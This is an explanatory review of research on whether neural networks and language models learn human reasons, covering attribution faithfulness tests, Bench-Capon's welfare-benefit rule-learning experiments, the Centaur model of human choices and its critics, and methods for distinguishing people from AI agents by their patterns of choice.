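Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, improve a gentler test that blanks out words at random. When measuring sufficiency, the test is more likely to keep words that an explanation scores as more important. Huang and Chan noticed that this gives an unfair advantage to methods that assign higher scores, because more words are kept. A method that scores two words at 0.9 and 0.4 keeps 1.3 words on average, while one that scores them at 0.81 and 0.16 keeps 0.97, although both rank the words the same way. Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to whatever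 power makes the expected number of kept words equal. In this example the second pair is the square of the first, so the adjusted scores would be identical. This makes the comparison fairer, but the network still receives text with blanks in it.

Another approach is to replace deleted words instead of leaving gaps. LIME, a widely used explanation method, repeatedly deletes random words from a text and fits a simple surrogate to the changes in the network's predictions. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have a language model replace the deleted words with fluent alternatives, leaving the other words unchanged. Some replacements are meant to preserve the label and others to change it. On sentences from film reviews, the new method ranked a human-marked word above an unmarked one 68% of the time, compared with about 51% for ordinary LIME. This comparison tests plausibility,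 so it doesn't establish whether the explanations became more faithful. Replacing a word also tests how the network responds to a different word rather than to the original word's absence.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness to require that importance scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone alters the input, and that the model's training covered alterations of that kind. This is the cleanest solution so far, but it suits only models whose developers planned for the test. For other language models, a deletion score is best used to compare explanations of the same model, with random highlights as the baseline.

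### Plausible, faithful, both or neither

Plausibility and faithfulness scores can rank explanations of the same network differently. DeYoung and colleagues compared importance scores from attention weights with scores from LIME on the same network. On film reviews, attention agreed better with human marks (0.42 against 0.28, where 1 is perfect), but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.19 against 0.13). LIME has some advantage on the comprehensiveness test because both work by deleting words. On pairs of sentences, LIME did better on both measures.

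Banerjee and colleagues found that asking a model to explain its answers in English can bring its quoted evidence closer to human evidence while making its answers depend less on what it quotes. They gave two small language models texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali and asked for a label, quoted evidence and a written explanation, either in the language of the text or in English. The choice of language hardly affected accuracy. But when one model, Qwen, explained its answers about Hindi sentence pairs in English, the F1 between its quoted evidence and the human evidence rose from 0.42 to 0.47. The share of answers that changed when the researchers masked the model's quoted evidence, a measure of how comprehensive that evidence is, fell from 72% to 46%. Across 24 combinations of task, language and model, English explanations always made the quoted evidence less comprehensive, and in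 16 of them they brought it closer to the human evidence.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) proposes that a model that gives plausible reasons should be credited with producing reasons, but that further evidence is needed to credit it with explaining a decision. The table shows the four possibilities in the film example. Overlap scores distinguish between its rows, and deletion tests are meant to distinguish between its columns.

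| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | The network relies on "muddled" and "dull", and marks them | The network relies on "Friday", but marks "muddled" and "dull" |
| **Implausible** | The network relies on "Friday", and marks it | The network relies on "muddled" and "dull", but marks "Friday" |

The networks at the top left and bottom right both use the person's evidence, but an overlap score would be higher for the two in the top row.

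## Learning a known rule from its decisions alone

Deletion tests show which parts of an input a network needs, but not how it uses them. Researchers can check this more directly by writing the rule that determines the answers. They use a computer to apply the rule to thousands of invented cases, then train the network on only the cases and their verdicts. Because they know the exact rule, they can compare it with the network's behaviour without relying on people to report their reasons.

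Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, used this approach to ask whether a network could decide legal cases for acceptable reasons. He invented a welfare benefit because he could not have judged the network's reasons in a real area of law that nobody fully understands.

### A benefit with six conditions

The benefit helps pensioners pay for visits to a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant must meet all six conditions:

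- be of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man)
- have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years
- be married to the patient
- not be absent from the UK
- have no more than £3,000 in capital
- live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

These conditions depend on 12 features of a case. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones as noise, so the networks had 64 inputs. Half of the 2,400 training cases were eligible. The other 1,200 were in six groups of 200, each designed to fail one of the conditions, with the remaining values random. He trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers between input and output). They decided between 98.75% and 99.25% of 2,000 new cases correctly.

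He then tested the age condition with made-up claimants aged 0 to 100 who met every other condition. The output should have jumped from 0 to 1 at 60 for women and 65 for men. Instead, the networks with one and two hidden layers gave an output close to 1 at every age, so they would have granted the benefit even to young children. The network with three hidden layers did respond to age, but it accepted people far too young, and its age thresholds for men and women differed by 15 years instead of 5. It was also the least accurate of the three. All three networks ignored the distance condition.

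### How four conditions gave 99% accuracy

Because the other values were random, a case designed to fail one condition usually failed several. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) reports an average of 4.1 failed conditions out of six. One failed condition is enough to refuse a claim, so a network could miss most of them and still refuse.

Bench-Capon calculated how many ineligible cases a network would reject if it had learned only some of the conditions, assuming that a random claimant fails any given condition half the time. A network that had learned one condition would reject the 200 cases designed to fail it and half of the other 1,000, or 700 of the 1,200 ineligible cases. With two conditions it would reject 1,000, with three 1,125 and with four 1,175. If it also accepted every eligible case, a network that had learned four conditions would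 make 25 errors in 2,400 cases, for an accuracy of 98.95%.

The age and distance conditions may have mattered even less than this suggests. With the ranges of values that Steging and colleagues used, a random claimant has a 19% chance of meeting the contributions condition, 50% for marriage, 50% for absence and 30% for capital. The chance of meeting all four is about 1.4%, so only about six of the 400 cases designed to fail on age or distance would meet the other four conditions. Only those six, about one in 400 of all training cases, would penalise a network for ignoring both age and distance.

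Steging, Renooij and colleagues, in *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law* (2023), expected the two missing conditions, age and distance, to be the hardest of the six to learn, because in both the effect of one feature depends on another. Living near the hospital helps an in-patient's claim but defeats an out-patient's, so distance alone does not predict whether the claim succeeds. Other learning methods have had trouble with different conditions. One program that learned explicit rules from the same data was highly accurate, but its rules did not include contributions.

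### More cases or better ones

To fix this, Bench-Capon changed the training cases so that each ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition. The original networks had scored only 72% to 77% on test cases of this kind. After retraining, the networks with one and two hidden layers scored 98% on them and did as well as before on the original test. (The third network never got much above 80% in training.) The age condition now had the right five-year gap between the sexes, but it took effect 15 years too early, at 45 for women and 50 for men. The distance condition switched at 40 miles instead of 50.

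Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment with modern software, running each version 50 times. Type A is their name for the original kind of data, and type B is the single-failure kind. They used training sets of 2,400 and 50,000 cases. They also built two test sets of 40,000 cases each. In the Age-Gender set, claimants meet every other condition, so the right answer depends only on age and sex. In the Patient-Distance set, it depends only on distance and the type of patient. The table gives mean accuracies from *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, as ranges across networks with one, two and three hidden layers.

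| Training data | Type A test | Type B test | Age-Gender | Patient-Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 type A | 98.9–99.0% | 71.0–72.6% | 50.5–53.2% | 50.0–50.1% |
| 50,000 type A | 99.8% | 81.0–83.5% | 60.2–65.0% | 64.2–66.5% |
| 2,400 type B | 94.0–96.1% | 86.3–90.5% | 83.8–86.4% | 74.6–85.8% |
| 50,000 type B | 99.0–99.6% | 97.5–98.5% | 96.7–98.5% | 95.7–97.2% |

A network that gave everyone the same answer would score 50% on the Patient-Distance set, and one that refused everyone would score 57.5% on the Age-Gender set. The networks trained on 2,400 type A cases did no better than these baselines on either set. With about twenty times as many type A cases, the scores rose to between 60% and 67%, still well below those of networks trained on 2,400 type B cases.

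Training with the small type B set lowered accuracy on ordinary type A cases by three to five points. With 50,000 type B cases, that drop almost disappeared, and the networks applied the age condition at 60 and 65, the correct ages. They still got up to 4.3% of the Patient-Distance cases wrong.

Steging and colleagues tested whether the networks could learn these two conditions at all, using a simplified benefit that depended only on age and distance, with no noise features. Networks trained on 50,000 type A cases now scored at least 99.7% on age and 97.8% on distance. In this task, a network that ignored the distance condition would get nearly 10% of the training cases wrong, so learning it would substantially reduce training error. The simplified task also had far fewer inputs, which must have helped.

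### A real law with the same problem

Dutch tort law sets out when someone must repair damage they have caused. Steging and colleagues reduced two articles of the civil code to five conditions on ten yes-or-no facts. These facts can combine into 1,024 possible cases, and the duty to repair exists in 112 of them. Networks trained on all the possible cases were almost perfect, but they could have achieved this by memorizing the cases. Networks trained on only 500 cases, covering about 35% of the possibilities, still scored 98% to 99% on the ordinary test.

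One of the conditions is that the act must be imputable to the person, whether through their own fault, by law or by common opinion. On a test set for this condition the networks scored 91% to 94%. That sounds good until one notices that 112 of its 128 cases have the answer "yes", so a network that always said "yes" would score 87.5%. The mistakes fell on the other 16 cases, and the accuracies imply that the networks got about 45% to 70% of those wrong. (Steging and colleagues themselves give an error rate of 87.5%, which does not fit their accuracy scores.)

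The reason is much the same as with the welfare benefit. Any one of three grounds makes an act imputable, so the condition rarely fails. It decides the outcome by itself in only 16 of the 1,024 possible cases, so a network that ignored imputability could be right in 98.4% of all 1,024 cases.

### Testing one condition at a time

Steging and colleagues compare their test sets to unit tests, which programmers write to check one component of a program at a time. An expert picks a condition and builds cases that satisfy all the others, so that a model can do well only if it has learned that condition. If the model does badly, the expert redesigns the training data and tests again. The method works for any kind of model because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

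For the same reason, a perfect score shows that the network gives the rule's answers where the condition matters, but not that it computes them as the rule does. The score also can't detect errors on cases the test set leaves out. The Age-Gender set uses only ages that are multiples of five, so a network that accepted women from the age of 57 would pass.

Measures of feature importance are not enough to show that a network has learned the rule. *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) applied LIME and a similar method, SHAP, to networks of this kind and found that a network can be accurate and rely on the relevant features without having learned the rule properly. For example, a network that accepts men from age 50 uses age but applies the wrong threshold.

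The first experiments used clean and plentiful data, which lawyers rarely have. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023), Steging, Renooij and Verheij studied the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Legal experts had already broken it down into five issues, all of which must hold for a violation, and 32 yes-or-no factors. The score was a correlation between predicted and true verdicts, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. A network trained on 5,000 invented cases scored 99.5 overall, but 93.1 and 94.9 on the test sets for the two most complex issues. When each non-violation in the training data failed on only one issue, these two scores rose to 98.3 and 99.1. The redesigned data helped most when there were few training cases. It also tended to help on the single-issue tests when the researchers randomly reversed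 up to about 40% of the factors in the training data.

### Tests on language models

*Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes a close equivalent for language models, in which a model is fine-tuned on false sums. The answer is 18 too high if the first number is at least as large as the second, and 9 too high otherwise, so 30 + 20 is 68 but 20 + 30 is 59. Separate scores for each half of the rule, and for pairs of equal numbers, would show if a model had learned "larger than" instead of "at least as large as". If a model adds 9 where it should add 18, it has learned both amounts but not when to use them.

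A law of physics can also serve as the known rule. The transformer in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) learned to predict the orbits of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. But when the researchers gave it a small amount of new information and tested how it extrapolated to the forces on the planets, its predictions fitted a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) points out that this happened even with 20 billion tokens (units of training data), so a large amount of data was again not enough.

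Unlike Bench-Capon's networks, a language model can be asked what the rule is. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) had models infer hidden rules of games from examples and compared their stated rules with the true ones. In one poker variant, hands with alternating odd and even values beat any straight, but a model proposed that the colours of the suits had to alternate. A model also may not be using the rule it states. In a small pilot reported in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026), a language model received a published rule and records of exceptions to it. It decided new cases about as accurately as O'Hare's proposed method, but two identical requests produced different statements of the rule.

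Other researchers put the rule in the prompt, which tests whether a model can follow a rule rather than discover one. Test sets for particular parts of the rule are just as useful here. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) told models to believe witnesses unless someone testifies that they are lying. They then gave the models chains of up to 25 witnesses, each accusing the one before. The first witness is believable only if the chain has an odd number of people. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 72% right overall, but it did well mainly on odd chains, because it tended to believe the first witness regardless of the chain's length. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview got all 75 of its chains right.

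Later models do better on rules like these, though some still fail on particular parts. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which is mainly about chains of exceptions, all the leading models tested on the English-language requirement for British citizenship scored 100%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano scored 48.8%. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested language models as classifiers, with an instruction to mark any medical note containing a code word as urgent. They scored 91% to 100% on near-synonyms and decoy code words, but only 28% to 31% on longer words that contain the code word, such as "velvetwood". The instruction covered a code word mentioned "anywhere" in the note, so some of these errors may come from ambiguity in the rule.

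### When nobody knows the rule

Bench-Capon had written the conditions himself, which was the only reason he could see that two were missing. He found nothing in the raw weights to suggest that sex mattered more than some of the noise features. He also trained a network in reverse, to produce typical features from a verdict, and ranked the features by how far they stood out. The top twelve included two noise features but not distance or type of patient.

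Bench-Capon also could not have told from accuracy whether a network had learned the conditions, because each network scored well on cases like those it had trained on either way. He thought real claims might resemble the cases that failed only one condition, since people with no chance of qualifying seldom apply, but he warned that this assumes claimants understand the rules.

The remedy and the test both require knowing the rule's conditions, because both use claimants who fail exactly one of them. Anyone who knows the whole rule could program it directly or build it into the network, so the method is most useful to people who know only part of it. If they know that age matters, they can take a claimant whom officials accepted, change only the age, and see whether the network's decision changes. An expert can also help a great deal by explaining a few of the mistakes. *Arguments, Rules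 and Cases in Law* describes a rule-learning program that recovered the welfare rule almost exactly, apart from a slightly wrong distance, after an expert had explained six misclassified cases. But many human choices have no known rule behind them, so there is not even one known condition to check the network against.

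## Training on large records of human choices

Even when nobody knows the rule behind people's choices, researchers can collect a very large number of choices and train a network to predict them. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model this way and named it Centaur. Their data record what people chose in psychological experiments, but not why. If Centaur reasons as people do, it must have learned to do so from those choices or from the human writing the language model had already been trained on.

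### Building Centaur

Binz and colleagues first assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The experiments cover gambling, memory, planning, learning from feedback and several other areas. The researchers rewrote each experiment by hand as plain text. Each transcript gives the instructions and then one participant's whole session, trial by trial. In one experiment, participants learn which trees grow well in two gardens. A typical line describes a tree by its leafiness and branchiness, and records that the participant pressed J to reject it and that accepting it would have earned 50 points.

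They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They left those weights unchanged and trained additional ones, 0.15% as many. The loss counted only the text that represented participants' choices, so training did not reward Centaur for predicting the instructions or the outcomes. One pass through the data took about five days on a single processor.

This loss function treats the participant's choice as correct even when it cost them money, because the aim is to predict what people do rather than what they should do.

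### New people and altered tasks

For the main test, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. For each choice, Centaur was given the test participant's session up to that point and assigned a probability to every possible response. Its score was the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave the participant's actual choice, so lower is better. A model that always gives two options equal probabilities scores 0.69.

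| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | not tested |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to what the person did, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. The cognitive models are formulas that psychologists have developed for particular kinds of task, such as prospect theory for gambles. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment, but it had the advantage of being able to adapt its predictions to each person's habits from the earlier part of the session. Binz and colleagues gave each cognitive model a single set of parameters for everyone, so a model of learning used the same learning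 rate for all participants.

The other three tests used experiments that were not in the training data. One was a version of the two-step task with magic carpets in place of spaceships. In the Psych-101 version, participants choose between two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other, and on each planet the participant picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Another test added a third option to a task in which people learn by trial and error which of two options pays better. The cognitive model, whose parameters came from the two-option version, did little better than random guessing, which would score 1.10. The last test was on logical reasoning, and Binz and colleagues had kept all studies of that subject out of the training data.

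In six further experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games, Centaur again predicted choices better than Llama, although in one the difference could easily have been due to chance. A smaller version, built in the same way from a Llama model with 8 billion weights, predicted choices well in experiments close to its training data but less reliably in unfamiliar ones. Some of Centaur's success on new tasks may therefore come from what the larger Llama model had learned before it was trained on choices.

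All these scores depend on giving the model a person's earlier choices. Binz and colleagues also had Centaur complete three experiments by itself, adding its own choices to the text as it went. On the task with two options, it earned an average of 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people. On the two-step task, some people repeat a choice of ship that led to treasure, while others consider the ships' usual routes and switch if the treasure followed an unusual flight. Centaur's runs included both strategies and mixtures of the two, much as a group of people's would. In the third experiment, Centaur predicted the moves of either people or artificial players in economic games. It was right about people 64% of the time and about artificial players 35% of the time, a gap similar to the one human participants had shown.

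Binz and colleagues conclude that Centaur captures human behaviour across a wide range of areas, and regard it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Russell Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who had reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said in the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All* that no earlier model could do all these tasks the way a human subject does. But several cognitive scientists doubted whether Centaur accurately mimics human thought processes (O'Grady, 2025, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*).

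### Predicting from earlier choices

If Centaur works out what a person would do in a given task, it should do badly when the text no longer describes the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tried this on the four tasks where Centaur had fitted people best. They changed the text in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the trial-by-trial record.
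- They deleted everything except the participant's choices, leaving little more than a string of letters.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output J at every choice, whatever the rest of the text said.

Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks, both when the instructions were missing and when the instructions were to answer J. Given only the letters, it beat them on two of the four. It did best on every task with the original text. Liu and Ding accept that Centaur is sensitive to context, but add that the original text may have helped only because it most resembled the training data. They conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

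The order to output J is the weakest part of their case. Centaur was trained to predict participants, not to obey instructions, and the record below the order showed a participant who had been pressing other keys as well. A person asked to guess that participant's next move would ignore the order too. The result without instructions can also be read another way, because the record still showed what each tree looked like and what each choice earned, so a careful reader could work out the task. Neither reply applies to the test that used only the string of letters. On two tasks, Centaur could predict people better from their previous key presses alone than the cognitive models could with full information about the task.

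People's choices are partly predictable from their previous choices because they have habits, such as repeating the last response or alternating. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from these dependencies between successive choices. Centaur still beat cognitive models when Xie and Zhu removed the task description from the text, but it did worse than those models on some tasks when they removed the history of choices.

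A check by Binz and colleagues supports this. For two experiments, they estimated a noise ceiling, which is meant to be the best score that the randomness in people's choices allows. Centaur scored well above the ceiling, because the estimate ignores patterns that run from one choice to the next. When they had Centaur predict each choice separately, it reached only about half of the ceiling and did about as well as the cognitive models. So in these two experiments, its whole advantage over them came from the context.

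In Centaur's defence, habits are part of human behaviour, and a cognitive model that leaves them out is incomplete. Centaur's simulated runs of the two-step task also suggest that it learned more than habits. To follow the strategy that takes routes into account, it had to respond to where the ship went and whether there was treasure, which it could not do just by repeating or alternating choices. But that evidence comes from one well-known task. The headline scores combine success at predicting choices from a person's habits with success at predicting them from the problem the person faces, and only the second has much to do with how people reason.

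### Prediction without a mechanism

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, accept that Centaur predicts well and praise Psych-101, but they deny that Centaur is a model of cognition. A theory of cognition proposes mechanisms, such as a memory that fades, and so rules out some results. They point out that no serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones. Centaur could learn to predict that pattern, or almost any other regular pattern, if it were in the training data. If Centaur's predictions failed, nobody would know which idea about the mind to give up, because Centaur does not propose any.

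Binz and colleagues' test with artificial players, whom Centaur failed to predict, does not clearly answer this. Orr and colleagues object to the test's method, and the same training on artificial players' moves would presumably have produced a good model of them.

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, looked for behaviour that no person could produce. Centaur recalled up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people typically manage about seven. The researchers could also prompt it to give response times of one millisecond. The second result is weaker evidence, because response times in Psych-101 are text for the model to predict and are unrelated to how long it takes to respond. A defender could say that both tests go beyond the experiments Centaur was trained on, and that more data on the limits of memory would correct the errors. Such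 data would probably make Centaur's answers more human, but the model would have learned only that people tend to get the eighth digit wrong, whereas people get it wrong because their memory is full.

The best reply to Orr and colleagues is that a model can help people find an explanation without being one. Binz and colleagues tried this with an experiment in which people chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe the participants' strategy, and turned its description into a formula that picks the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follows the most reliable expert. They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula got wrong, and found that people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A new formula that weighs both considerations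 fitted the choices as well as Centaur did, scoring 71.7 on a measure where lower is better, against 72.5 for Centaur and 181.7 for the first formula. People can read this formula and test it in new experiments. The researchers learned from Centaur only that the first formula had left something out, but without Centaur they would have needed far more data to learn it.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* tries to measure how human Centaur's mechanism is. It lists four requirements for doing the two-step task as people do: learning gradually from feedback, planning with knowledge of the routes, holding information in memory, and having a limited memory. Centaur gets credit only for holding information, which gives it a structural score of 0.17 out of 1. It scores 0.37 for generality, since it cannot see or move, and 0.96 for matching human performance. The structural score counts for half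 of the total, which is 0.42. Changing the weights by up to 30% gives totals between 0.32 and 0.51.

The lack of a memory limit is hard to dispute, but the failures to plan and to learn are less certain because they were inferred from Centaur's design, not from tests of its internal activity. The case against planning is that nothing in the design explicitly represents the routes, but trained networks often represent things that nobody built into them. The case against learning is that Centaur's weights stay fixed during a session, although its predictions change as the record of feedback grows.

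The same paper reports that general-purpose language models not fine-tuned on human choices can fit people's choices on the two-step task nearly as well as Centaur, with scores of 0.54 to 0.58 against Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). However, these models had access to which aliens would give treasure on the current trial, and participants did not. When the researchers withheld this information from two of the models, their scores rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about what guessing would give. Centaur's fit is therefore harder to reproduce than the first comparison suggests.

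### Response times and brain scans

Binz and colleagues also offer response times as evidence. People tend to respond more slowly when they are less certain. Centaur's uncertainty about each choice accounted for 87% of the variation in nearly four million response times, compared with 75% for Llama's and 77% for the cognitive models'. But *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* points out that this uncertainty is calculated from the choice probabilities. Any model that gets those probabilities right will also predict which choices take people longer, whatever steps it uses to get them.

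Brain scans could provide more evidence about the computation. Centaur's internal activity predicted the scans of people doing the two-step task better than Llama's did, even though Centaur was not trained on brain data. Orr and colleagues are unconvinced because Binz and colleagues had to fit a separate statistical model for each person and brain region, and the match may only reflect features of the task that any system doing it has to register. The detailed results give this objection some support. The predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants responded with their right hands. Binz and colleagues suggest that Centaur's success at predicting choices may explain the accuracy in this region.

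*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* tried to show how easily such matches arise. In its experiment, language models invented activity levels for 14 brain regions that correlated with real ones at up to 0.93. But the prompt contained an example of typical activity, and the models may largely have copied it. The result is a good reason to distrust high correlations of this kind, but it does not show that Centaur's correlation arose in the same way.

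### Patterns in how choices unfold

Two players can finish a card game with the same winnings after making different sequences of choices. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, used such differences to tell people from AI agents. Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company that sells human verification, so they have a commercial interest in finding that people and AI agents can be told apart.

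The researchers gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and to agents running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all leading models in 2025. On 13 tasks, the agents' scores did not differ significantly from people's. They also calculated what they call process features, such as how often a player repeats a choice after a win, or the order in which someone clicks the squares of a CAPTCHA (a picture puzzle websites use to block bots).

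On the 13 matched tasks, a classifier that used these features had an average AUC of 0.88. AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen agent, so guessing would give 0.5. A classifier that used only the scores had an AUC of 0.55. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose these tasks for their similar scores, and most tasks had several features but only one score.

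Process features are patterns in what someone does. They measure fidelity in answers in more detail than a score can, but despite their name, they do not reveal the computation behind those answers. They can still rule out some theories. For example, a player who almost never changes deck after a loss is probably not learning much from losses.

### Adding the patterns to the loss

Rmus and colleagues then tried to train the differences away. They used three tasks that work as text: a card game with risky and safer decks, a sorting task with a hidden rule that changes, and a task where players pay to uncover numbers before deciding which of two rows has the higher values. They fine-tuned five models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights, in two ways. Action imitation trained a model to predict each human choice, as Centaur's training did, but on one task at a time. Process training used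 this loss:

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda \sum_k w_k \, d_k^2, \qquad d_k = \frac{m_k - h_k}{s_k}$$

The first term is the loss from action imitation. The second compares the model with people on each process feature $k$. The researchers have the model play a complete simulated game and measure the feature, which gives $m_k$. They subtract the human average, $h_k$, and divide by the human standard deviation, $s_k$, so that a given gap counts for more on features where people vary little. They then square the result, $d_k$, so that large gaps add disproportionately to the loss. The weight $w_k$ gives extra emphasis to features that are slow to improve, and λ again sets the importance of the second term.

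One feature of the card game is stickiness, the tendency to choose the same deck again. Suppose people do this on 45% of turns on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A model that does it on 30% of turns is one standard deviation away, so its penalty is 1. At 15%, two standard deviations away, the penalty would be 4. The researchers calculate the model's stickiness from its probabilities, because training requires a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's weights, and a count of repeated choices does not. If the model has just picked deck C and gives C a probability of 0.30 for the next turn, that turn contributes 0.30 to its stickiness.

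The table gives the difference between the models' averages and people's, in standard deviations. Each figure is an average over features, tasks and the five model sizes. For comparison, the three leading models without fine-tuning differed from people by 1.07 to 1.65 standard deviations.

| | Features used in process training | Other features of the same task | A new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 0.40 | – |
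| Action imitation | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Process training | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.66 |

Process training brought models much closer to people on the features in its loss. It was hardly better than action imitation on other features of the same task, and slightly worse on a new task. A classifier trained to spot machines gave similar results. It mistook 66% of the process-trained models' games for human ones when it used the features from training, 39% when it used other features, and 20% on a new task. For the best model without fine-tuning, the figure was 18%.

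The results suggest that the models learned to produce particular statistics rather than to play like people, since a human way of playing should have affected other features too. Another weakness is that the loss compares the model only with the average person. A model whose every game had exactly the average stickiness would score perfectly on that feature, even though people vary a great deal.

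### Explanations learned from choices

Zhu and Xie, who had criticised Centaur for relying on earlier choices, also tried to make this kind of model explain its predictions. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a formula scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Unlike methods that imitate people's written reasoning, this approach did not require anyone to write explanations for the model to copy.

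The data came from more than 14,000 problems in which people chose between two options, such as $27 for certain or a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion weights, wrote out its reasoning and then predicted what share of people would choose each option. The main reward was 1 minus the error, so if 71% of people took the gamble and the model predicted 61%, the reward was 0.90. A smaller reward encouraged the model to give its reasoning first and its prediction in the right format. The model made 12 attempts at each problem. Training made the text of the better-than-average attempts, including the reasoning, more likely and the text of the others less likely.

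On new problems, the typical error fell from about 26 percentage points to 12. Fine-tuning the same model directly on the choices, including with Centaur's method, gave almost the same accuracy without any reasoning. A specialised network from earlier research was slightly more accurate than all of these, with an error of about 11 points.

To find out whether the reasoning affected the predictions, Zhu and colleagues swapped it between models. They removed the final prediction from the trained model's text and had the original model continue from there. The original model's error fell from 26 points to 15. When the trained model continued from the original model's reasoning, its error rose to 26 points, so it lost all of its improvement. Reasoning from the models fine-tuned only on choices did not help the original model.

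The swap is good evidence that the trained model's predictions depend on the text it writes, but weaker evidence that they depend on the psychological reasons in that text, because the researchers removed only the formatted prediction at the end. The remaining text may still have indicated roughly how many people would choose each option.

The trained model's reasoning was also slightly more plausible than the original model's. Twenty people, mostly graduate students and researchers, each compared the two on ten problems, and they found the trained model's reasoning more reasonable 61.5% of the time.

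Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the model's reasoning follows the data by replacing the human choices with artificial ones. In one test, the choices always favoured the option with the higher average payoff. The model soon wrote mostly about average payoffs, but it still sometimes mentioned people's dislike of risk, which had played no part in the choices. In another test, the choices depended only on which option had fewer possible outcomes. The model learned to predict them very well but still gave irrelevant reasons more often than the correct one, as avoidance of complexity rose only from about sixteenth to sixth among its most frequent reasons. The researchers blame the prompt, which still asked about human decisions.

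This makes it hard to learn about people from the explanations of real choices. Average payoffs and dislike of risk appeared most often in the model's explanations, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that psychologists should therefore pay more attention to rational accounts of decision-making. But dislike of risk also appeared in explanations of choices that showed none, so how often a reason appears is a poor guide to what influenced people. The model also predicted only the share of people who chose each option, and many mixtures of strategies can produce the same share. Recordings of people thinking aloud as they choose could help narrow these down.

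The method also depends on what the original model already knows. With a weaker model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, reinforcement learning left an error of about 23 points, while ordinary fine-tuning on the choices reduced it to 13. The weaker model could learn to predict people's choices but failed to calculate and compare average payoffs in its written reasoning. Zhu and colleagues doubt that even a strong model would discover a new theory this way. They think a model trained on text from before prospect theory would probably not have discovered the theory through reinforcement learning on people's choices.

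## Training on the evidence people mark in texts and images

Highlights show part of what people based their choices on, which a record of the choices alone does not. Most methods of training on highlights use the two-part loss, whose second term penalises differences between the network's importance scores and the human marks. After training, the network gets texts or photographs without marks, and researchers hope it will rely on the evidence a person would have marked.

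### Training the attention weights

In attention regularisation, the importance scores are a transformer's attention weights. Kamp and colleagues used this loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}}(y, \hat{y}) + L_{\text{attention}}(a, \hat{a})$$

The first term is the usual penalty for predicting the label $\hat{y}$ when the right one is $y$. In the second, $a$ is the human mask, with a 1 for each marked word and a 0 for every other word, and $\hat{a}$ contains the attention weights from the network's last layer, the one closest to the prediction. The term is a binary cross-entropy, which for a text of $T$ words is

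$$L_{\text{attention}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[a_t \log \hat{a}_t + (1-a_t)\log(1-\hat{a}_t)\big]$$

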